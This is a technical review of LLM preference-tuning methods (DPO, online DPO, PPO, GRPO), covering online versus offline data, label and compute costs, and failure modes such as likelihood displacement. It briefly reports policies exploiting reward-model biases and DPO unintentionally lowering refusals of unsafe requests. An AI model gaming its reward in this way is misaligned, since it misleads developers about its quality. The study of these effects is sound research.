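Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, to train 770-million-parameter T5 models on four datasets (summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations). An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair in place of human judges. Offline IPO trained directly on these pairs. Online IPO first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new pairs that the policy generated during training.

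The online runs therefore had no extra information about what the judge preferred, and some of their labels were wrong because they came from an imperfect copy of the judge. Even so, at a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally had the higher win rate, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain it, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, beta values and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs.

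They then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of response | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking pairs | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Almost no correlation |
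| Contrastive losses are the problem | Imitate the better response of each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. If a new run starts from the same model and receives the saved pairs in their original order, it repeats the online run exactly. Shuffling keeps the same responses and labels but changes when the model sees them, so it gets pairs from late in the online run at the start of training and early pairs near the end. This mismatch removed most of the online run's benefit. But a small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date.

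The test of response quality supports the same conclusion. The final online policy wrote much better responses than the starting model, but pairs of those responses were poor training data for the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model itself. The original datasets were also hard to improve on, probably because the starting model had been fine-tuned on their responses and so wrote similar ones.

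Ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a policy wrote. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies but ranked slightly under half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. An offline policy can learn to rank two stored responses correctly without becoming more likely to write responses like the better one.

The order of the data mattered less when the model simply imitated the better response in each pair. In that case, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as training online. Old data may therefore harm training with contrastive losses more than it harms imitation.

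These experiments used small models of an older type, and the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. They left out PPO because it has no standard offline version. The results show that training on fresh responses can make a large difference under a DPO-style loss, but not how much of PPO's lead it explains.

### When fresh responses matter most

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates two features that PPO has and simple imitation lacks. One is generating new responses during training. The other is what the paper calls a "negative gradient", meaning that the loss makes some responses less likely as well as making others more likely.

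| | Pushes bad responses down | Only pushes good responses up |
|---|---|---|
| Generates new responses | PPO, REINFORCE | Repeatedly imitating the best of several new responses |
| Uses fixed responses | DPO, IPO | Fine-tuning on the chosen responses |

In experiments on small artificial problems and on language models trained with two preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, training on fresh responses generally improved on offline imitation. So did using a negative gradient, which trains the model to make rejected responses less likely, and combining the two helped more than either alone. DPO already uses a negative gradient, so in this framework it mainly lacks fresh responses.

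Both features helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the best kind of response to a prompt has a probability of 0.1% under the starting model. About 0.2% of the pairs sampled from that model will include one. If training on similar responses raises the probability to 5%, almost 10% of new pairs will include one, and the policy can learn from it directly. Offline training does not use these new pairs. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline imitation can be enough when the reference model already assigns high probability to good responses.

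To explain the effect of the negative gradient, they argue that a loss that only raises the probability of responses tends to spread it across every good response in the data, whereas a loss that also lowers the probability of some responses can quickly concentrate it on a few good ones. They call this concentration "mode-seeking" and show mathematically that reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses share it.

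### DPO and GRPO in one pipeline

If DPO trails GRPO because it lacks new responses, online DPO should do about as well as GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran DPO offline, semi-online and online, and used the same code, prompts and rewards for every method. Their offline DPO used responses from the starting model, so the only problem with those responses was that they became outdated as the model changed during training.

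The first task was mathematics, with verifiable rewards. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
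| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On MATH-500, online DPO scored 5 points higher than offline DPO but only 0.6 points higher than GRPO. The other two tests show the same pattern, although the AMC 2023 scores have standard errors of about 5 points. The standard errors come from 50 sampled answers to each problem, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

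DPO worked as well with responses up to 100 updates old as with completely new ones. But in the mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model in semi-online and online DPO, which they didn't do in offline DPO. Some of the improvement over offline DPO could come from that change.

The instruction-following runs don't have this problem because the reference model stayed fixed in all of them. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model scored the responses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

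| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 61.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 61.9 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
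| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 60.9 |

The original paper appears to have swapped the headings of two of these columns, AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) and Arena-Hard (GPT-4). The paper gives a single standard error for AlpacaEval scores and a two-sided interval for Arena-Hard scores, but these are reversed in the two columns. Another table in the paper also lists 32.0 and 62.8 as AlpacaEval scores from GPT-4o. Correcting the headings makes little difference to the conclusions. Lanchantin and colleagues report that online DPO improved on offline DPO by 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard, and the corrected figures are about 58% and 44%.

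GRPO's average lead over offline DPO was 18.6 points. Making DPO online added 21.8 points, and replacing its loss with GRPO's then lowered the average by 3.2. Fresh responses therefore account for all of GRPO's lead in this experiment. GRPO beat online DPO only on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Refreshing every 10 updates gave DPO 87% of the benefit of full online training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable on this task, so it isn't clear that older responses would work as well here as in mathematics.

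Two changes to the DPO loss, both tested with fresh responses, made no substantial difference in mathematics. The first paired every correct answer in a group with every incorrect one, so that DPO used all the responses, as GRPO does. The second added GRPO's loss to this version of DPO.

The comparison used a simple version of GRPO. It took one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and the formula in the paper subtracts the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation. Other versions might do better or worse. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested only one starting model.

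### Starting from weaker and stronger models

Bhaskar and colleagues found that offline DPO did worse than both PPO and GRPO when training started from pre-trained models that they had fine-tuned. They also tried all three methods on the developers' instruction-tuned models, which they fine-tuned again, and on pre-trained models without fine-tuning.

In each cell, the first number is the average over seven benchmarks without written reasoning, and the second is the average with it.

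| | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 36.2 / 37.8 | 40.0 / 43.0 | 45.5 / 48.5 | 45.1 / 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 32.0 / 34.1 | 34.5 / 37.9 | 38.5 / 42.2 | 40.0 / 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained only | 3.4 / 1.4 | 6.8 / 4.3 | 23.2 / 25.6 | 25.4 / 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pre-trained only | 11.9 / 10.6 | 21.6 / 22.9 | 8.3 / 10.0 | 33.5 / 36.4 |

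Each method used about 60,000 scored responses, eight for each of 7,560 prompts, so the online methods did not win by getting more scores from the reward model. The starting model generated all of DPO's responses, while PPO and GRPO collected theirs as the policy improved.

The pre-trained Llama model was so bad at conversation that even the better response in a pair was probably poor. DPO improved its score by about 3 points, while GRPO improved it by 22 points without written reasoning and 27 with it. This fits Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh responses help most when the starting model rarely writes good ones.

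Training on fresh responses doesn't always improve a model. PPO left the pre-trained Qwen model slightly worse than before, although GRPO worked well with the same prompts and reward model, and even offline DPO gained 10 to 12 points. The problem must lie in how PPO learned from its responses. Its value model may be the cause, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

PPO and GRPO were much closer on models that had been fine-tuned first. Across the eight comparisons on those models, including the four from the earlier starting points, PPO led DPO by an average of 3.6 points and GRPO led PPO by 1.6. GRPO's lead over PPO reflects differences in how the two online methods use their responses. Without an online DPO run, we can't tell whether PPO's lead over DPO comes from fresh responses, the loss or both.

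### A case where online DPO did not help

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found that offline DPO did slightly better than online DPO. The study trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and tested it on seven Danish tasks. For the offline run, the model generated 64 responses to each prompt and a separate reward model scored them. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. Offline DPO improved the average result by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

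They suggest that online training lets the policy exploit the reward model's biases, because the policy keeps adjusting to new scores. Offline training avoids this feedback loop, since the reward model scores the responses only once. The risk is real, but the loop doesn't always make online training worse. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model, and their online DPO performed far better than offline DPO.

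The difference between the two studies may come from the tests. Many of the Danish tasks measure reading comprehension, knowledge or grammar, where training a policy to score higher on a reward model may help little. Zhang and colleagues also measured open-ended writing, but not for the online run.

The online run also had weaker data. To save compute, it generated only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of getting at least one response two or more standard deviations below the average falls from 77% with 64 responses to 31% with 16. The online pairs therefore had less contrast on average. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as suggestive because it covers only one language and one online method.

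Another of their experiments kept the training offline but changed which model wrote the responses. When they replaced EuroLLM's own responses with those of aya-3B, a smaller model, DPO's average gain across seven languages fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2. They conclude that the gain depends on whether the model wrote the responses itself, rather than on their quality. The evidence for this is weak. The difference is small, it was reversed in Danish, and aya-3B is also a weaker model, so the quality of the responses probably changed too.

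### Making old responses work

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the importance of fresh data. It argues that offline training, though usually worse than online training, can match it with a modified loss.

To measure the gap, Liu and colleagues first ran DPO, KTO and GRPO both offline and online on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts, the reward model and the number of examples were the same, but other models had written the offline responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the online versions' win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. GRPO also did worse offline, so its loss alone doesn't explain its success. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that PPO restricted to fixed data performs about as well as offline DPO.

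They then made two changes to each loss. Every few steps, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. They also clipped the ratio between each token's probability under the policy and under the reference model to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it entered the loss. With both changes, offline DPO, KTO and GRPO all performed about as well as their online versions. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap. The same changes helped online training only slightly.

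Liu and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, the account of human decision-making behind KTO. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and clipping is meant to imitate this distortion. The experiments don't test that explanation directly, and the method also worked in mathematics, where a correct answer doesn't depend on perception. A simpler possibility is that the changes limit the damage from old data. With a recent reference model, the loss measures progress from the current policy, and clipping stops a token from affecting the update once its probability has moved too far.

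The method needs responses that are fairly likely under the starting model. Liu and colleagues divided the data into quarters by average log-probability per token, and training on the lowest quarter gave significantly worse results. In that quarter, the typical probability of a token was between about 36% and 70%. Tang and colleagues had also found that offline data works better when it resembles what the starting model would write. Old responses from another model can therefore substitute for fresh ones, but only if the policy could plausibly have written them.

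In mathematics, they tested the effect of response age alone. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, but generated responses only once every 64 steps, in batches 64 times as large. This did significantly worse than online GRPO. Their changes closed the gap, and both versions reached 59.3% on MATH-500. Unlike the unmodified GRPO, Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO had worked with responses up to 100 updates old on similar problems. The models and losses differ, but both successful runs updated the reference model during training, which may partly explain why they tolerated older responses.

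### How much is left for the loss

For the standard versions of DPO and GRPO, the best estimate is that fresh responses explain nearly all of GRPO's lead, though this rests mainly on one 8-billion-parameter model. The share depends on the loss, because training on old responses does more harm under some losses than others.

The evidence on PPO is less complete, because none of these studies compared it with online DPO. Liu and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO also outperformed DPO trained in repeated rounds. Something besides fresh responses therefore seems to contribute to PPO's lead in some settings. However, those rounds refreshed the responses less often than true online training would, so the experiments may have understated what DPO can do.

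## What does each method cost in labels, rollouts and compute?

Offline DPO needs far less compute than PPO or GRPO because it generates no responses during training. It has no similar advantage in labels, since PPO and GRPO can use a reward model trained on one set of labels to score any number of new responses.

Most of the measured run times come from two families of open models built at the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares DPO with PPO on the same prompts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family trained with DPO and then a version of GRPO. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the measured GPU-hours for each stage of Olmo 3.

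| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | One for every training pair | New ones for every update, in practice from a model | Enough to train a reward model | Enough to train a reward model, or none if answers can be checked |
| Rollouts per batch | 0 | Several per prompt, of which two are used | 64 in the runs of Ivison and colleagues, 224 for Tülu 3 | 512 in the runs of Wu and colleagues |
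| Models in memory | 2, or 1 with stored reference values | 3 | 4 | 3, or 2 with an answer checker |
| Example of training time | 4 hours on one server (Tülu 3, 8B) | Probably close to GRPO's | 28 hours on two servers (Tülu 3, 8B) | 95,900 GPU-hours (Olmo 3 reasoning model, 32B) |

The GRPO figure is for a much larger model that generates very long responses, so it isn't comparable with the other two. For the same Olmo 3 model, DPO took 661 GPU-hours.

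### Which labels matter more than how many

Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. The model averaged 56.8 on their benchmarks before preference training. The table shows seven of the results.

| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 51.5 |
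| SHP-2 | Votes on web forums | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web forums | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | A model | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 60,908 | 61.0 |

HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs, and half a million pairs from SHP-2 barely changed the average score. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data made the model worse, mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

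More labels from the same source helped DPO only slightly. Ivison and colleagues cut several datasets to 60,908 pairs to compare DPO with PPO. Using the full dataset instead raised DPO's average score by 0.3 points for HH-RLHF (2.6 times as many pairs), 0.8 for Nectar (3 times) and 1.1 for StackExchange (8 times).

The best and worst datasets were 9.5 points apart, while PPO's average lead over DPO with identical labels was 0.7 points. The 9.5-point gap somewhat exaggerates the importance of data, because a developer who tests a few datasets will avoid the worst ones. But UltraFeedback, the best dataset, still beat Nectar, the second best, by 1.8 points. Data can matter this much because DPO and PPO both learn what the labellers preferred. If labellers ignored whether a program ran, neither algorithm can learn from their labels to prefer programs that run.

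The way labels are derived from ratings also affects the results. UltraFeedback rates each response overall and on several separate qualities. Training on labels based on the average of the separate ratings gave a score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for labels based on the overall rating. That difference is as large as PPO's average lead over DPO. Using responses from stronger models did not raise scores. With 10,000 pairs from strong, middling or weak models, DPO averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

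Adding new prompts improves DPO more than adding pairs for existing prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, which can be paired in several ways. Tülu 3 expanded the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts, and DPO's average performance stayed about the same. Performance improved when the added pairs came from new prompts.

Developers can even build preference pairs without a judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. Training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but training it on the pairs improved it. The 7B reasoning model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics test with verifiable answers, rose from 57.6% to 62.7%. Some of the pairs must be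 mislabelled, but mistakes should be uncommon because the difference between the two models is so large.

### Reusing labels on new prompts

Offline DPO needs a labelled pair for every prompt it learns from. The other three methods can also learn from unlabelled prompts, because a reward model can score the responses.

This works only if the reward model can judge responses to the new prompts. Ivison and colleagues tested PPO with school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set, scoring responses with a reward model instead of checking the answers. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, test accuracy rose from 46% to as much as 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, the mathematics prompts gave worse results than ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, probably because this reward model had seen little mathematics and judged it poorly.

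New prompts did not improve general performance either. Replacing some UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four reward models. In a test on Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. That test used one of the two 70B reward models. With the same reward model and the 13B policy, the change of prompts had lowered the average by only 0.4 points, so a good reward model can still fail badly with a different policy.

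Training the reward model on more labels does not reliably improve the policy. Ivison and colleagues trained another 13B reward model on about 260,000 pairs from several datasets, over four times as many as they used for the original. Its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the original reward model.

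### Choosing what to label

Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need by choosing pairs whose outcomes are hard to predict, because those labels provide the most information. If a reward model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, the label provides about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when the chance is 50%.

When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer one response to another, it may not yet have learned which one they prefer, or it may have learned that people are evenly split. In the second case, another label adds almost no information.

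One way to tell these cases apart is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a group for Thompson sampling, which picks one model at random and proposes a response that it scores highly. The choice of model matters mainly when the models disagree, so the system tries different responses and collects labels where its reward estimates are least certain.

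*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO; Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) needs only one policy. It adds a term to the online DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model. This pushes the policy to try responses that the reference model rarely gives, and the new labels show whether they are good. XPO is meant to address poor coverage, where the best responses are too rare in the data to learn from.

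Many related methods have followed. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides selection methods into those that look for uncertain pairs, such as APL (active preference learning), and those that look for pairs with a clear winner. The first kind is useful before labelling, when a developer wants pairs whose outcome is unknown, and the second is useful after labelling, because pairs with a clear winner are less likely to be mislabelled.

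Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold reduction in labels from a better way of collecting them. The choice of which pairs to label may explain only part of that reduction, because their system also updated its reward model as labels arrived.

### Why generating responses is so expensive

The number of models explains only part of the difference in compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) breaks each method into its steps, which makes a rough estimate possible. Suppose all the models are the same size and a forward pass over one token takes 1 unit of compute. Training a model on that token then takes about 3 units, because it adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about 2 units.

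If running one model on one token takes 1 unit of compute, PPO uses 10 units per response token: 1 to generate it, 3 to run the reference, reward and value models on it, and 6 to train the policy and value model. GRPO uses 6 because it has no value model. Offline DPO only runs the reference model and trains the policy, which takes 4 units, or 3 if the developer has stored the reference model's outputs.

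Online DPO can use less compute than GRPO by this measure. With eight responses to a prompt, GRPO needs 48 units for each token of response length. Online DPO generates and scores all eight (16 units) but trains on only two (8 units), so it needs 24 in total. The saving in time should be smaller, since both methods generate eight responses.

PPO therefore needs about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token as offline DPO. The measured gap in *Tulu 3* was much larger. PPO took 28 hours on two servers and DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much server time. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. *Tulu 3* used the same prompts for both methods but trained the reward model only once and did not tune it, so PPO might have done better with more work.

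The larger gap likely exists because a model has to generate text one token at a time, so a 1,000-token response takes 1,000 sequential steps. When DPO trains on a stored response, it can process all the tokens at once. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, generation took over 95% of the training time.

Generating more responses in parallel makes much better use of the hardware. Ivison and colleagues put more prompts in each PPO batch and kept the number of updates the same.

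| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Training hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60,908 | 60 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 60,908 | 12 | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 121,816 | 16 | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 243,632 | 32 | 61.4 |

The last run generated four times as many responses as the first in about half the time, so the number of rollouts is a poor guide to how long training takes. The faster runs scored slightly lower, perhaps because some responses were out of date by the time the policy trained on them. The fastest run scored 61.1, about the same as DPO's 61.0 on the same data. But the standard PPO set-up scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 here, so differences of half a point may be noise.

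Two changes described earlier also make generation more efficient. Semi-online DPO refreshes its responses less often, so it can generate many at once, and GRPO with groups of two needs fewer rollouts.

PPO also requires training a reward model. For the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, this took 9 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours on eight GPUs for the whole DPO stage. However, a developer can train the reward model once and reuse it for several PPO runs.

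### How the gap grows with longer responses

The gap in compute between DPO and reinforcement learning varied widely within the Olmo 3 family. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out long reasoning first. The table shows the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues measured for the final runs. The reinforcement-learning figures include both generation and training.

| Model | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
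|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 |

The Think models' rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The GPUs that updated the policy spent about 75% of their time idle, waiting for new responses, even though the developers had worked hard to make generation faster.

These ratios compare stages that did different jobs. The reinforcement-learning stage started from the DPO-trained model and used different prompts and mostly verifiable rewards. The DPO figures also exclude the compute used to create the preference pairs. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different type of GPU, to generate data for fine-tuning and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues do not break that total down by stage.

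Final runs use only a small part of the total compute. Including experiments and failed runs, the Olmo 3 project used about 67,000 GPU-hours on DPO and 1.41 million on reinforcement learning, or 21 times as many. In the final runs alone, reinforcement learning used 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO. The ratio was smaller for the whole project because the team experimented proportionally more with DPO, using 34 GPU-hours on development for each one in the final run, compared with 11 for reinforcement learning.

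### What developers choose

DPO first became popular because developers could get it to work. Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models described as "aligned" had been trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then showed that DPO could produce good open models.

Developers may choose DPO to save compute and effort, even when they expect PPO to give a better model. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model. Later that year, the Tülu 3 team, which included several of the same researchers, chose length-normalised DPO for preference tuning because it was simpler and faster. They used PPO mainly for a later stage with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3's developers kept DPO but replaced PPO with GRPO in that later stage.

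Ettinger and colleagues report that most developers of open reasoning models, with SmolLM3 as an exception, had skipped preference tuning because earlier work had treated it mainly as a way to match human values and preferences. They instead used DPO to improve reasoning before reinforcement learning.

The DPO and reinforcement-learning stages improved different skills in the 7B Think model, as measured by two verifiable tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, DPO raised the score from 67.8 to 75.1, and reinforcement learning added only 0.1. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, DPO lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88.2. The reinforcement-learning stage included training on exact instructions with automatic checks, so its large gain on IFEval may come from the data and rewards rather than from GRPO.

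Developers' choices are weak evidence about which algorithm is better, because they also depend on the available code, data and hardware, and a team rarely builds separate versions of the same model to compare algorithms. The Tülu and Olmo teams also share researchers and software, so their decisions aren't independent evidence for DPO.

Developers' choices show where they expect extra compute to help. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run on the 32B Think model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Performance was still improving when they stopped because of limited compute. They had found it important to stop DPO training early, so a larger budget might not have helped DPO as much.

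## How does training go wrong under each method?

DPO can make the chosen response less likely, and badly tuned PPO can leave a model worse than it was before training. GRPO can favour long wrong answers and narrow the policy to a few answers. Some of these failures come from online training or the reward rather than the loss, so they also occur under other methods.

### When the chosen response loses probability

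The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses "likelihood displacement". Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

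Researchers had previously attributed the fall to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt made a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall during DPO, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained, besides variants of the chosen one |
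|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | None listed |

In the last row, the probability went to other ways of writing "Yes", which is harmless. The catastrophic cases occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

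This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and stores a list of the same length for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its list and the hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. The subtraction cancels much of what the two tokens have in common.

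In an invented example, each word's list has two numbers, one for negativity and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Moving the hidden state by "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.5, −1), lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, but raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. If the model starts with 80% on "No" and 10% on each of the others, three such moves leave 28% on "No", 0.1% on "Never" and 71% on "Yes". The DPO loss has fallen as intended, because "No" is now 340 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times.

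For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). If H(y) is the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of response y, then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen).

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

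Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when DPO trains it to refuse them. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of each model's own responses to unsafe requests, with refusals preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Using the starting model's own responses therefore does not prevent displacement, and it can produce the near-identical pairs that cause it.

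*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to another cause, the shape of the logarithm. Raising the probability of a token in the chosen response from 90% to 100% adds only 0.11 to the difference that the loss measures, but lowering a rejected token's probability towards zero can add any amount, so the rejected response can dominate training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that, in a 410-million-parameter model trained on dialogue, the lost probability tended to shift to outputs to which the model already assigned high probability.

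### Do the remedies work?

Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, proposed a loss called DPOP. It adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

DPOP loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (s(chosen) − s(rejected) − lambda × max(0, −s(chosen)))).

In the earlier worked pair, the second move made both responses less likely, with log-ratios of −3 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one. With lambda at 1, the penalty cancels the improvement and the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693. The loss for the first move stays at 0.474 because that move made the chosen response more likely. A simpler remedy is to add an imitation term that trains the model to reproduce the chosen response.

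In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the fall in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, but refusals fell again when they kept more than 15% of the pairs.

Harsh filtering is less suitable for general preference data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compared the remedies on two measures of alignment performance. The fine-tuned starting model scored 3.7 and 10.2, DPOP 4.5 and 4.0, and DPO with an imitation term 4.3 and 8.5. CHES filtering scored 8.1 and 13.9 when it kept 90% of the pairs, but 6.2 and 11.9 when it kept half. DPOP and the imitation term, which hold up the chosen response's probability, therefore did little for quality here, and discarding half the pairs rather than a tenth lowered both of CHES filtering's scores.

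Other results also suggest that displacement is only part of the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reduced displacement by replacing the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with another divergence. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an imitation term kept the chosen responses from losing much probability, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

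Some displacement is a normal part of learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. The average of s(chosen) is then roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it starts at zero and can only fall as the policy changes. In the paper's experiments, win rates rose at first as the average fell, then declined as it fell further.

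Displacement may also be less common in online training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the chosen responses did not lose much probability in their semi-online and online DPO runs on mathematics, and that adding an imitation term did not help.

### Overoptimisation with and without a reward model

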